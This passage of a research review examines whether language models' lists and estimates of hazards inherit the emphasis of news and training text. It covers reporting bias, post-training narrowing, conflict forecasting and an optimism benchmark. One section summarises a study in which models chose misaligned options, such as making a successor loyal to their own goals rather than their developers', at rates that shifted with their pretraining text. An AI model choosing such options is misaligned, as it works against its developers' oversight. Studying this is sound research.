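Journalists write a great deal about socioeconomic harms, so a lack of news coverage doesn't seem to explain why these harms make up a small share of the records. Rao and colleagues suggest that the news is less likely to report systemic harms because their effects are slow and hard to trace. However, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) sorted AI coverage from six countries into the same seven categories, using GPT-4o to find 36,793 negative impacts in 12,385 articles from January 2022 to October 2024. Socioeconomic and environmental risks appeared in 37.3% of the US articles, more than any other category. An article can count in several categories, but if the shares were rescaled to add up to 100%, this one would still be roughly a quarter, compared with 4% of incidents.

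Structural harms therefore seem to drop out mostly between the news and the database. An article about AI and inequality may describe a trend or a forecast without reporting an event that a volunteer could enter. Researchers and journalists both look far too concerned with structural harm when compared with the database, but they would look that way even if their concern were fully justified, because the database admits only events.

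Rao and colleagues call the researchers' emphasis forward-looking. That may be right, but their incident data can't support it. Employment statistics and electricity use would make a better reference distribution for some of these harms, because officials and utilities record them whether or not journalists are interested. Someone would still have to work out how much of any change was due to AI.

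In the six-country study, the risks that news articles emphasised also varied by country and by the outlet's political leaning. Socioeconomic and environmental risks appeared in 44.6% of South African articles but only 25.1% of Israeli ones. Within the United States, right-wing outlets mentioned them in 25.7% of articles and centre-right outlets in 40.2%. Right-wing outlets mentioned malicious use more often, in 43.1% of articles, some of which accused the government of using AI to push a leftist agenda. Researchers testing whether a model inherits the emphasis of the news therefore have to choose which countries and outlets to compare it with.

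The scope of the records also affects which harms they emphasise. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database and other sources, looking for chatbot failures that harmed the organisation running the chatbot. Misinformation, including invented facts, made up more than a third of the cases they kept, compared with 13% in Rao and colleagues' count. Intentional abuse caused only 15% of the *RealHarm* cases. The work comes from Giskard, which sells testing for AI systems. A business that relied on *RealHarm* would worry most about its chatbot making things up, and would give fraud less attention than if it relied on the broader count.

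Mundane failures may be missing from both the writing and the records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that individual failures may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine, so more of them go unrecorded. Studies of the news can miss them too. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analysed 16,312 articles from 27 countries and found societal risks in 50.6%, existential risks in 7.2% and environmental risks in 1.9%. They left system and operational risks, which could include service disruptions, out of their results along with five other categories, because GPT-4o did not label those six categories reliably enough.

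Writing about language models in health seems even less likely to cover the manager's missing item, a nightly job that stops copying referrals. *AI as We Describe It* examines 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and posts on the subject and finds that they mostly describe isolated cases, seldom discuss risks in any depth, and usually reduce those risks to the quality of information. That pattern fits a chatbot that gives bad medical advice but not the stopped job. That failure wouldn't enter an AI incident database either, unless someone traced it to an AI system, so these records can't show whether a model is wrong to leave it out.

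A database built from news can also make a biased model look accurate. A model that copied the emphasis of reported incidents would match the records well, and the regression test would wrongly indicate that it was tracking real harm. Rao and colleagues recommend that tools for anticipating risks draw on incident databases and similar collections instead of relying on a language model alone. That would tie the suggestions to real cases, but the tools would have the same gaps as the databases.

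### Comparing models' answers with the news

*Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) reports an early test of whether models name the same harms from AI as journalists do. It draws on 91,930 articles about AI published between January 2020 and June 2023 by 266 news sites in 30 countries. Of these, 17,590 mentioned negative impacts. GPT-3.5 summarised those impacts and described each technology without mentioning anything negative. Matching the descriptions to the impacts produced 37,689 pairs. One pair might link a description of driverless cars to the risk of crashes.

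The researchers kept 514 pairs for testing and gave each description to four models. They told GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to write a single negative impact in one sentence. They had fine-tuned the other two, GPT-3 and Mistral-7B, meaning trained them further, on 32,035 of the remaining pairs to respond to a description with an impact from the news. The researchers used topic-modelling software to group the news impacts into ten categories, named the categories by hand, and used them to compare the models' answers.

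| Impact | News | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B-Instruct | GPT-3, fine-tuned | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | 42.0% | 26.7% | 25.3% | 36.0% | 41.8% |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 23.7% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 9.9% |
| Economic | 9.9% | 24.5% | 33.5% | 8.9% | 13.9% |
| Accuracy and reliability | 7.2% | 9.3% | 7.0% | 11.2% | 8.8% |
| AI governance | 7.2% | 0.8% | 0% | 9.1% | 6.4% |
| Miscellaneous | 6.4% | 3.7% | 8.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
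| Physical and digital harms | 5.3% | 7.8% | 4.7% | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Security | 2.3% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| AI-generated content | 1.9% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Autonomous system safety | 1.2% | 0% | 0.8% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

Economic harms such as job losses appeared two and a half times as often in GPT-4's answers as in the news articles, while societal harms such as disinformation appeared much less often. About 28% of GPT-4's answers would have to move to another category for the two distributions to match. The figure is 27% for Mistral-7B-Instruct, 13% for the fine-tuned GPT-3 and 10% for the fine-tuned Mistral-7B. Two random samples of about 500 impacts from the same source would typically differ by about 6% on this measure.

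GPT-4 also largely missed some kinds of harm that the much smaller fine-tuned Mistral-7B covered. It gave no answers about the safety of autonomous systems or the difficulty of telling AI-generated content from the real thing, and hardly any about governance. Given a description of driverless cars, GPT-4 named the loss of drivers' jobs, while the fine-tuned Mistral-7B named accidents. The fine-tuned model neglected security, though, and 9% of its outputs weren't negative impacts, whereas all of GPT-4's were.

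Despite these gaps, GPT-4 might well have included car crashes if it had been asked for ten impacts. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, explain that they built the data around single impacts so that users could run a fine-tuned model as many times as they liked, but the test used only one answer per description. If a model gives job losses a probability of 45% and crashes 40%, and always returns the more probable answer, crashes will never appear in its answers.

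The gap in governance partly reflects what the researchers counted as a harm. For example, the fine-tuned Mistral-7B listed the "need for a global regulatory framework for AI". Journalists often report such demands, but a need for regulation is not itself a negative impact. GPT-4, given the same description, named the spread of misinformation, which answers the question better.

The mismatch between GPT-4's list of harms and news coverage is also weak evidence against the idea that the model inherited its emphasis from its training text. That text included far more than news, and OpenAI has not published the mix. The emphasis on job losses could have come from other writing, from post-training or from the wording of the request. Nobody can tell whether GPT-4's list reflects its training text without knowing how much each harm featured there.

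The fine-tuned models come closer to showing that models inherit the emphasis of their training text, because the researchers knew exactly which text they had added. Mistral-7B-Instruct and the fine-tuned Mistral-7B both started from the same pretrained model. Societal harms made up about 25% of the answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct and 42% of those from the version fine-tuned on news, almost exactly their share in the news. The models' later training can explain this difference, but the harm that AI does in the world can't, because it was the same for both.

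The fine-tuned models seem to have inherited the news's omissions as well. Academic classifications of AI harms include alienation and loss of agency, meaning people's loss of control over their own choices. Allaham and colleagues did not find these harms in their news sample, and the models fine-tuned on it did not name them either. This is better evidence of inheritance than GPT-4's gaps, because the news did contain the categories that GPT-4 missed.

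This evidence is still thin. Ten broad categories can hide a rare topic, and Allaham and colleagues say only that the two harms were missing at that level of detail. When they later sorted news from six countries into the MIT categories, they found overreliance and loss of agency in 9.3% of articles. That category is broader and the articles are mostly more recent, so both findings could be right, but the earlier news may have covered agency more than it seemed to. The experiment also didn't test Mistral-7B before fine-tuning, so alienation may have been missing from the model's answers even before it was trained on news.

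A stronger test would be to fine-tune copies of one model on articles with different emphases, such as those from left-wing and right-wing outlets, and ask each copy for long lists of harms. Because actual harm would be the same for all the copies, any consistent difference between their lists would come from the text. Allaham and colleagues suggest, without having tried it, that developers could use this effect deliberately, for example by adding more environmental harms to the training examples so that a model names them more often.

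A search for repeats of the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026 found none. GPT-4 and Mistral-7B are several generations old, and newer models may produce quite different lists. Fine-tuning also gives a text much more influence than pretraining does, because pretraining mixes news articles into an enormous amount of other writing, while the last training these models received taught them to answer with impacts taken from the news.

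## How training turns frequency in text into a model's judgements

A model trained last on news can pick up the news's emphasis. Ordinary training passes on emphasis less directly. People write about some events and ignore others, pretraining turns their text into probabilities, and post-training changes those probabilities. When a user then asks for ten risks, the model omits any it would have listed after the tenth. Simple arithmetic shows how much each step could change a hazard's prominence. Researchers have tested some of these steps, but mostly with trivia questions, metaphors and famous names, so applying their results to hazards takes some guesswork.

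### From events to text

Suppose two things go wrong in a country's hospitals. Referral imports stop 90 times a year, and somebody writes about 1% of these failures. Hackers break in 10 times a year, and somebody writes about half of the break-ins. On average, that produces 0.9 reports of stopped imports and 5 reports of break-ins a year. Break-ins are 10% of the events but about 85% of the reports (5/5.9).

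In general, let *r* be how often each kind of event happens and *s* the chance that somebody writes about one. The share of the text that goes to kind *i* is

d_i = r_i s_i / Σ_j r_j s_j

The text is skewed only when *s* differs between kinds of event. If *s* is the same for every kind, it cancels out of the fraction, however low it is.

This skew is the reporting bias that Gordon and Van Durme described in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. For crashes, they set the counts beside US transport statistics for 2006, which makes it possible to work out both shares:

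| Vehicle | Crashes | Share of crashes | Mentions | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 97.7% | 1,748,832 | 66.7% |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 2.3% | 269,158 | 10.3% |
| Plane | 83 | 0.002% | 603,933 | 23.0% |

Each plane crash got about 18,000 times as many mentions as each car crash. This ratio only roughly indicates the difference in *s*, because the web text also covers other years, other countries and films. A plane crash can kill far more people than a car crash, so some of the extra attention may be reasonable.

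Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias to two habits of good communication. Writers leave out what readers already take for granted and include what will interest them. Even an unusual event goes unmentioned if it seems trivial. A stopped import is routine to the technicians who restart it and dull to everyone else, so both habits make people less likely to write about it. If nobody notices that it stopped, *s* is zero.

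Models partly overcome reporting bias. In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) gave five pretrained models pairs of sentences and checked which sentence in each pair got the higher probability. When one sentence described something impossible, such as a laptop buying a teacher, the models favoured the possible version in 96% of pairs. When both events were possible but one was unlikely, such as a boy tutoring his nanny, they favoured the likely version in only 78%, where guessing would give 50%. Kauf and colleagues suggest reporting bias as one explanation, because writers almost never describe impossible events but often describe unlikely ones. Hazard lists depend on the harder kind of judgement, because almost everything on them is possible and the user wants to know what is likely.

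The models' probabilities in that study also depended on wording. When two sentences described the same event in different words, people's plausibility ratings for them were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation for the models' probabilities was between 0.27 and 0.56, and common words tended to raise the probability in most models. This could further disadvantage mundane failures. A job that stops copying referrals without raising an error, for example, has no common name like "data breach".

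Shwartz and Choi found in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* that pretrained models gave better estimates for ordinary things that people seldom mention than the text alone would suggest. But the models overestimated very rare things, which amplified the bias in their training text.

### From text to predictions

During pretraining, a model gives a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the continuation that the writer actually used. Suppose that after "the software failed because of", 85% of texts go on to hackers and 15% to a stopped import. If the model gives hackers a probability of *q*, its average penalty is

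L(q) = −0.85 ln q − 0.15 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.85/*q* + 0.15/(1 − *q*), which is zero only when *q* is 0.85. The model therefore gets its lowest average penalty, 0.42, by repeating the writers' proportions. A model that gave the true proportions of 10% and 90% would have an average penalty of 1.97, and further training would push it away from the truth. The same argument works for any number of continuations.

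The best prediction also depends on the preceding words. The best prediction after "the main risks of hospital software are" depends on which risks writers put in such lists. The best prediction after "the number of Americans who died of diabetes in 2023 was" is the figure in official reports, and how often newspapers mention diabetes in principle hardly matters. A model can therefore give a skewed list of risks but accurate figures.

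Gordon and Van Durme note that reporting bias varies by genre, which suggests that a model's answer also depends on how the request is worded. A request that reads like a maintenance log entry should lead the model to name different faults from one that reads like a newspaper feature.

In the regression test for inheritance, *b* (the effect of more writing) is 1 for a model that repeats the proportions in its text. The developers of the OLMo models publish the training text, so *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) could count how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appeared in it. The study then repeatedly asked two OLMo models which of two names was more popular and turned the answers into a ranking.

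For the larger model, this ranking had an average correlation of 0.795 with the ranking by mentions. But the researchers had chosen only the most and least mentioned names, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The average correlation was 0.51 among the most-mentioned names alone and 0.31 among the least-mentioned.

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow the training text more closely than they follow real popularity, measured by visits to Wikipedia pages. Their correlations don't establish this, because they compare the training text with the judgements and with the page visits, but not the judgements with the visits. Popularity is also an unusually favourable case for a model that judges by how often something is mentioned, because being popular, unlike being dangerous, largely consists of being talked about.

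### When the text states the answer

A statistic in the training text helps only if the model can recall it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested recall with trivia questions such as where Dante was born. For each question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer (here, Dante and Florence). BLOOM, the largest model they tested, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

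People with the relevant Wikipedia page in front of them did best on the questions about rare facts, so models probably don't struggle with those questions because they are inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested the cause directly by deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of one training collection, and training a new model on the rest. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents.

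Among questions with fewer than five documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, the number of documents that mentioned only one of them didn't predict accuracy. By the same logic, thousands of articles about hackers in hospitals may teach a model little about how often hospitals are hacked, unless some of them give the rate. Training on a different collection of text might not help much either, because a fact that was rare in one large collection was usually rare in the others. Across five such collections, the numbers of relevant documents for each question had rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

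Larger models need less repetition in their training text. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored each reference for accuracy. Across the 16 models in the main analysis, model size and the number of papers on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in scores. Ten times as many papers raised the score by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of papers is only a stand-in for the amount of training text on the topic, which the researchers couldn't count.

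Smith and colleagues' results suggest that a large enough model can recall even an obscure statistic, but no statistic exists for stopped imports.

### How post-training can exaggerate the emphasis

After pretraining, the imaginary model names stopped imports in 15% of its answers. Post-training could remove most of that share. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that the people who rate models' answers favour typical text, meaning text to which a pretrained model gives a high probability. They examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, and found that the more typical answer tended to get the higher mark for helpfulness. Typical text may also be easier to read, which raters could reasonably count as helpful.

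Zhang and colleagues then work out what such a preference does to a model. Suppose that an answer's reward is its true quality *u* plus α log *p*, where *p* is its probability after pretraining and α is the strength of the raters' preference. Post-training looks for the highest average reward but subtracts a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the pretrained model. The best compromise gives each answer a new probability proportional to

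p^γ × exp(u/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If two answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for both and cancels, leaving the original probabilities raised to a power greater than 1 and rescaled to total 100%. When α equals β, the power is 2. Squaring 0.15 and 0.85 gives 0.0225 and 0.7225, so after rescaling, the share of stopped imports falls from 15% to about 3%, even though they make up 90% of the events. In the regression, this model would have a *b* of 2.

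The power of 2 is only an illustration. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another. These estimates can't be put directly into the formula, because they are based on the average log probability per word or word fragment, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. Typicality also covers style, and a rater who likes conventional sentences may have no preference for conventional hazards. The result also assumes that the answers are equally good. If raters gave high marks to answers that named the import, the factor for quality could outweigh the squaring.

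Raters can't cause all of the narrowing, because much of it happens earlier, when the model learns from example answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning after each stage of training the Olmo 3 models. One version learned step-by-step reasoning from examples that two other models had written, and lost 62% of the original variety at this stage. Training on preferences removed another 4%. A second version, whose examples came from more sources, lost 38% when trained on the examples and 23% when trained on preferences. The two versions ended up with similar variety, 34% and 38% of the original respectively.

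Some of that loss of variety is an improvement, because a model's answers also become less varied when it stops giving wrong ones. Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on tasks with checkable answers. When they compared only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions and 38% on one programming test. Separating the effects for a list of hazards would require first deciding which hazards belong on it.

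The narrowing may even start in pretraining. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) asked pretrained models to complete metaphors. With a plain prompt, one model compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began with a cheerful phrase typical of an assistant, the same model compared time to a river in 87% of its answers.

They then included one comparison of time to a sandwich in a small set of fine-tuning examples, but the model still didn't use it. It took five to seven copies before the model did. One copy of a metaphor the model already favoured was enough to make that metaphor more common. If hazards behave like metaphors, one good example about a stopped import might have no effect, but a handful might work. This inference is very uncertain because the training set had only about a thousand examples, far fewer than commercial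 developers use.

Fortier and colleagues also report a preliminary finding that frequency in the training text doesn't by itself predict which metaphor a model will favour. This counts against the simplest version of the mechanism, although they say they did not analyse the pretraining text directly. Fine-tuning also doesn't always narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models give answers that are too varied, and that fine-tuning on examples can bring variety closer to the target whether it starts too high or too low.

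Users can undo some of the narrowing by asking a model for several answers and the probability of each, as Zhang and colleagues propose. In their tests, models asked directly for a US state mostly named a few, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for states with probabilities, its figures, averaged over ten attempts, closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of web text. This is unusually direct evidence that a model's answers can follow the number of mentions. It also means the remedy is limited by what people write. In the hospital example, a perfect version would raise the figure for stopped imports from 3% back to 15%, the writers' figure, when the true figure is 90%.

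### What a short list leaves out

If a hazard makes up 2% of a model's answers, and a list of ten risks is treated as ten independent draws, the hazard has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of appearing at least once. That chance would pass 50% at 35 draws and 90% at 114.

Sharpening makes this much worse. Suppose one hazard has a 40% share and thirty others have 2% each. Squaring and rescaling these shares leaves each of the thirty with about 0.23%, and the chance that ten draws include any particular one of them falls to 2.3%.

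A model rarely names the same risk twice in one list, so the items aren't independent draws. Once it has named the 40% hazard, the remaining places go to other hazards, which gives rare ones a better chance than the formula suggests. But a model might produce the same ten familiar risks every time, and then the eleventh would never appear.

Longer lists are an obvious remedy. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports tests of GPT-4o on simple questions with many correct answers. Lists of up to ten items covered 48% of the correct answers, those of up to twenty covered 67%, and those of up to a hundred covered 93%. A single answer covered about 6% on average, so ten could not have covered more than 61%, and much of the shortfall in the ten-item lists came from their length rather than the model. Asking for probabilities as well, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, did no better than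 just asking for all the answers.

A hospital manager who asks for fifty risks instead of ten will probably see more of the mundane ones. But the manager will have to read all fifty, and has no complete list to check how many are still missing.

### Changing the training text

The best way to find out what training text does is to change it and train the model again. Kandpal and colleagues did this for facts. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) did it for writing about AI, which includes a lot of discussion of risk. They pretrained four fairly small models. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text from which they had filtered most discussion of AI. The other two got the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

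The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers or users would want. In one scenario, the model had to choose whether its successor would be loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The artificial documents covered some of these scenarios but not others. The models chose the misaligned option at these rates:

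| Text about AI | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI and adding good examples have large effects in both columns, so the models probably hadn't just memorised particular scenarios. Adding extra bad examples has a small effect, and only on the scenarios that the documents covered. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind because of the cost, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance between training runs.

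Post-training weakened some of these differences and reversed one. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, and the model trained on extra examples of good behaviour chose it 9% of the time. But the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour now chose it less often than the model trained on ordinary text. We therefore can't predict a finished model's behaviour, or even the direction of the effect, from the emphasis of its training text alone.

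Tice and colleagues measured what models do, but didn't ask them how probable it is that an AI system will deceive its users or where deception belongs on a list of hazards. A model could choose the honest option every time and still rank deception as the top hazard, or choose the dishonest option and rank deception low. A direct test of whether emphasis in text changes a model's judgements of risk would train copies of the model on texts that differ in emphasis but keep any stated statistics the same, then ask each copy to rank the hazards and estimate their probabilities.

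### What could correct the skew

Published statistics are the most obvious correction, but some articles are also written to correct popular fears. An article saying that flying is safer than driving adds a mention of plane crashes to the training text, but it also gives the right comparison. It might make a model more likely to include plane crashes in a list of risks, and also more accurate when asked which form of travel is safer. This follows from how prediction works, but the size of either effect is unknown. Such articles are also much easier to find about planes than about hospital software.

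Gordon and Van Durme note that people rarely state what normally happens, but often reveal it when they describe an exception. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Similarly, a technician who writes that the nightly import ran without trouble for once implies that it usually has trouble. A model trained on such remarks could predict routine faults better than the number of reports would suggest.

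Step-by-step reasoning can also help a model recall what it has learned. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and concluded that the leading ones now store most of these facts but often fail to recall them. Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that a model couldn't give directly, and helped especially with rare facts. So a model that reasons might remember an obscure failure rate it would otherwise miss.

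There is less reason to expect reasoning to make answers more varied. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped their reasoning models from reasoning, accuracy on the harder tasks fell, but the variety of the final answers hardly changed. They didn't test hazard lists, where a model could use reasoning to check each part of the software for ways it could fail. It could then list the nightly import as a hazard even if almost nobody had written about one.

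## What models estimate from training alone

If a model inherits the emphasis of its training text, it should give higher estimates for harms that people write about more, at least when it has no other information. The closest test so far uses wars, because researchers count conflict deaths each month and some wars get far more news coverage than others. The results were mostly the opposite of what this theory predicts, as the two models tested predicted trouble most often in the countries whose conflicts got the least coverage.

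### Predicting escalation from a country's name

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, compared 22 countries from January 2020 to February 2026. Conflict events came from ACLED, a database of political violence and protests, and news articles from GDELT, an index of mainly English-language news. Dividing one by the other gives each country's attention ratio:

attention ratio = average articles per month / average conflict events per month

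Myanmar had 0.29 articles for each conflict event and Israel had 63.9, a 224-fold range according to Nemkova. Ukraine had more articles than any other country, 1.1 million, but it also had the most events, so its ratio was only 4.2. Poland had almost no conflict, but the refugee crisis next door pushed its ratio above 10.

Seven countries counted as under-covered, with at most two articles per event. They were Myanmar, Yemen and five African countries, including South Sudan and Somalia. Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland counted as over-covered, with more than ten. The other eleven fell in between.

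Nemkova then asked Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o a yes-or-no question: would conflict deaths in a given country over a given 30 days exceed 130% of their recent level? The models got the country's name and the dates, and nothing else. The 660 test cases covered the latest 30 months for each country, and violence escalated in 132 of them. The published scores make it possible to work out how often each model predicted an escalation:

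| Coverage | Cases | Actual escalations | Predicted by Llama | Predicted by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-covered | 210 | 25% | 100% | 69% |
| In between | 330 | 22% | 64% | 39% |
| Over-covered | 120 | 4% | 29% | 0% |

Neither model predicted escalation more often in over-covered countries than in under-covered ones. Llama predicted an escalation in every under-covered case. GPT-4o predicted none in the over-covered countries, so it missed all five that happened there, including the one in Israel in October 2023.

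The pattern is less consistent within the tiers. Of the 35 escalations Llama predicted in over-covered countries, 30 were in Israel, the most heavily covered country, where it predicted one every month. Llama predicted four times as many escalations as occurred in the under-covered countries, about three times as many in the middle group and seven times as many in the over-covered group. The last figure is based on only five actual escalations.

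Both models seem to have sorted countries into dangerous and safe ones. Llama gave the same answer for all 30 months in 18 of the 22 countries, and GPT-4o did so in 14. Nemkova concludes that the models categorize conflicts instead of forecasting them. The models may have been answering the easier question of whether a country is at war. For Myanmar, both predicted a jump in deaths in all 30 months. Fighting there was heavy throughout, but deaths jumped by the required amount in only three of those months.

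This sorting could itself come from the training text. The attention ratio has conflict events in its denominator, so countries with long and bloody wars tend to end up in the under-covered group. But how a model continues a sentence about South Sudan depends on what people usually write about the country, rather than on how many articles each battle got. If most of that writing is about fighting, and most writing about Poland isn't, a model that copied its text would predict violence in South Sudan and calm in Poland, however few articles mention South Sudan. Nemkova didn't measure what share of each country's coverage was about violence, so this explanation is a conjecture. The results are evidence against the simpler idea that more news coverage produces a higher estimate.

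### Comparing the models with a simple formula

Nemkova scored the forecasts with F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of predicted escalations that happened, and recall is the share of actual escalations that the forecaster predicted:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The first baseline always predicted an escalation. Because 20% of the cases were escalations, it had a recall of 1, a precision of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.333 without any skill. The second, called persistence, predicted an escalation whenever deaths in the past two weeks were more than 1.3 times those in the two weeks before. The third was a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula for yes-or-no outcomes. Its inputs were eleven measures of the latest 30 days of violence and did not include the country.

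| Forecaster | Under-covered | In between | Over-covered | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 |
| Persistence | 0.362 | 0.273 | 0.231 | 0.306 |
| Logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 |
| Llama, name and dates | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o, name and dates | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| Llama, with event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
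| GPT-4o, with event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.168 |

The regression did best overall, and the language models did little or no better than always saying yes. For the last two rows, Nemkova added monthly counts of conflict events from three earlier months to the question. This raised the scores in the over-covered countries and lowered them everywhere else.

The lower F1 scores make the event counts look more harmful than they were. With the counts, Llama predicted escalations in 33% of under-covered cases, 29% of those in between and 29% of over-covered ones. GPT-4o's figures were 20%, 25% and 23%. The large gap between the groups nearly disappeared, and both models came close to the true rate in the under-covered and middle groups. F1 fell because, when escalations are fairly common, a model can score well on it by predicting them everywhere. The models still couldn't pick the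 right months. When GPT-4o predicted an escalation in an under-covered country, it was right 19% of the time, while a random pick would have been right 25% of the time.

The comparison with the regression is also uneven. The regression used recent deaths, which the question was about, and Nemkova had fitted it to 968 earlier cases with known outcomes. The language models were given older data that counted events but not deaths, and no examples with known outcomes. When the question included only a name and dates, they had no information to distinguish one month from another after their training data ended. Both language models came out in 2024 and the test cases run into 2026, so the question itself partly explains why they gave the same answer every month.

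Nemkova acknowledges several of these limits, and that the study used only two models, both well behind today's best. The study is also correlational. The regression did about equally well regardless of a country's attention ratio, which is good evidence that under-covered wars aren't simply harder to predict. But Poland and South Sudan differ in far more than their news coverage, and 22 countries are too few to separate the effect of coverage from those other differences.

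### Probabilities that add up to more than 100%

A model's estimates can also lean towards good or bad outcomes in general, whether or not people write much about them. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, set out to measure this with what they call inverted pairs. They describe a situation, ask a model for the probability that it turns out well, and separately ask for the probability that it doesn't. The score is

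Skew = P(good) − (100 − P(bad))

In one scenario, a student has attended most classes before an exam but finds some topics unfamiliar. GPT-5.4 gave a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing. A 20% chance of failing implies an 80% chance of passing, so the Skew is 72 − 80 = −8. Cho and Koshiyama call a negative Skew pessimistic and a positive one optimistic.

They tested 16 models on 60 such scenarios. Fourteen had positive averages, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. GPT-5.4 averaged +10.0 despite its answer about the student. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) had negative averages.

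The formula doesn't support the word "optimistic", though. It rearranges to P(good) + P(bad) − 100, which treats good and bad outcomes exactly alike. A model that gave every project a 95% chance of success and a 5% chance of failure would have a Skew of zero. One that gave a 40% chance of success and a 70% chance of failure would score +10 and count as an optimist. The averages that Cho and Koshiyama report for six models, from a smaller run, show that this matters:

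| Model | Average P(good) | Average P(bad) | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 |

Four of the six models, including three that count as optimistic, gave failure a higher average probability than success. Haiku's positive score comes entirely from its high estimates of failure. The scenarios are invented, so there are no true answers to show whether 56% was too high.

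All 14 models gave too much probability, on average, to whichever outcome the question named. A hospital manager who asks about risks one at a time may therefore get an inflated estimate of how likely hackers are to steal patient records, and would probably get one for the nightly import too. But this inflation has nothing to do with how much people write about a risk. Cho and Koshiyama didn't choose scenarios on that basis, so their results can't show whether the estimate for hacking would be inflated more than the one for the import.

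The benchmark results show that post-training can increase or reduce distortion. Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven pretrained models with the chat versions made from them by post-training. The chat version had a lower Skew in all five Qwen pairs, by 6 to 16 points, and a higher one in all four Llama pairs, by 15 to 41 points. For example, Qwen3-14B went from +16.1 to −0.1, and Llama-3.1-70B from −3.1 to +12.2. Both models in a pair share the same pretraining text, so post-training must have caused the change. The size of the change is uncertain for the larger Llama models, because their pretrained versions gave usable answers only about 60% of the time.

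If a finished model overestimates a hazard, its pretraining text may not be the cause. A researcher would have to ask the pretrained version the same question before attributing the error to that text.

A comparison across languages supports the same conclusion. Skew varied nearly five times as much between models as it did across six languages for a single model. Cho and Koshiyama note that people write more positively in some languages than in others, and that the models didn't reproduce this difference. This is evidence that tone doesn't simply transfer from text to estimates, but it is weak because Skew doesn't really measure positivity.

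The scores also depended on the kind of question. In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, all seven models had positive scores when they rated how significant the opportunities and risks were, but six had negative scores when they rated how strongly they would recommend acting or not acting. So even for one model and one scenario, the skew in rankings or advice can't be inferred from the skew in probabilities.

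### Stating the base rate

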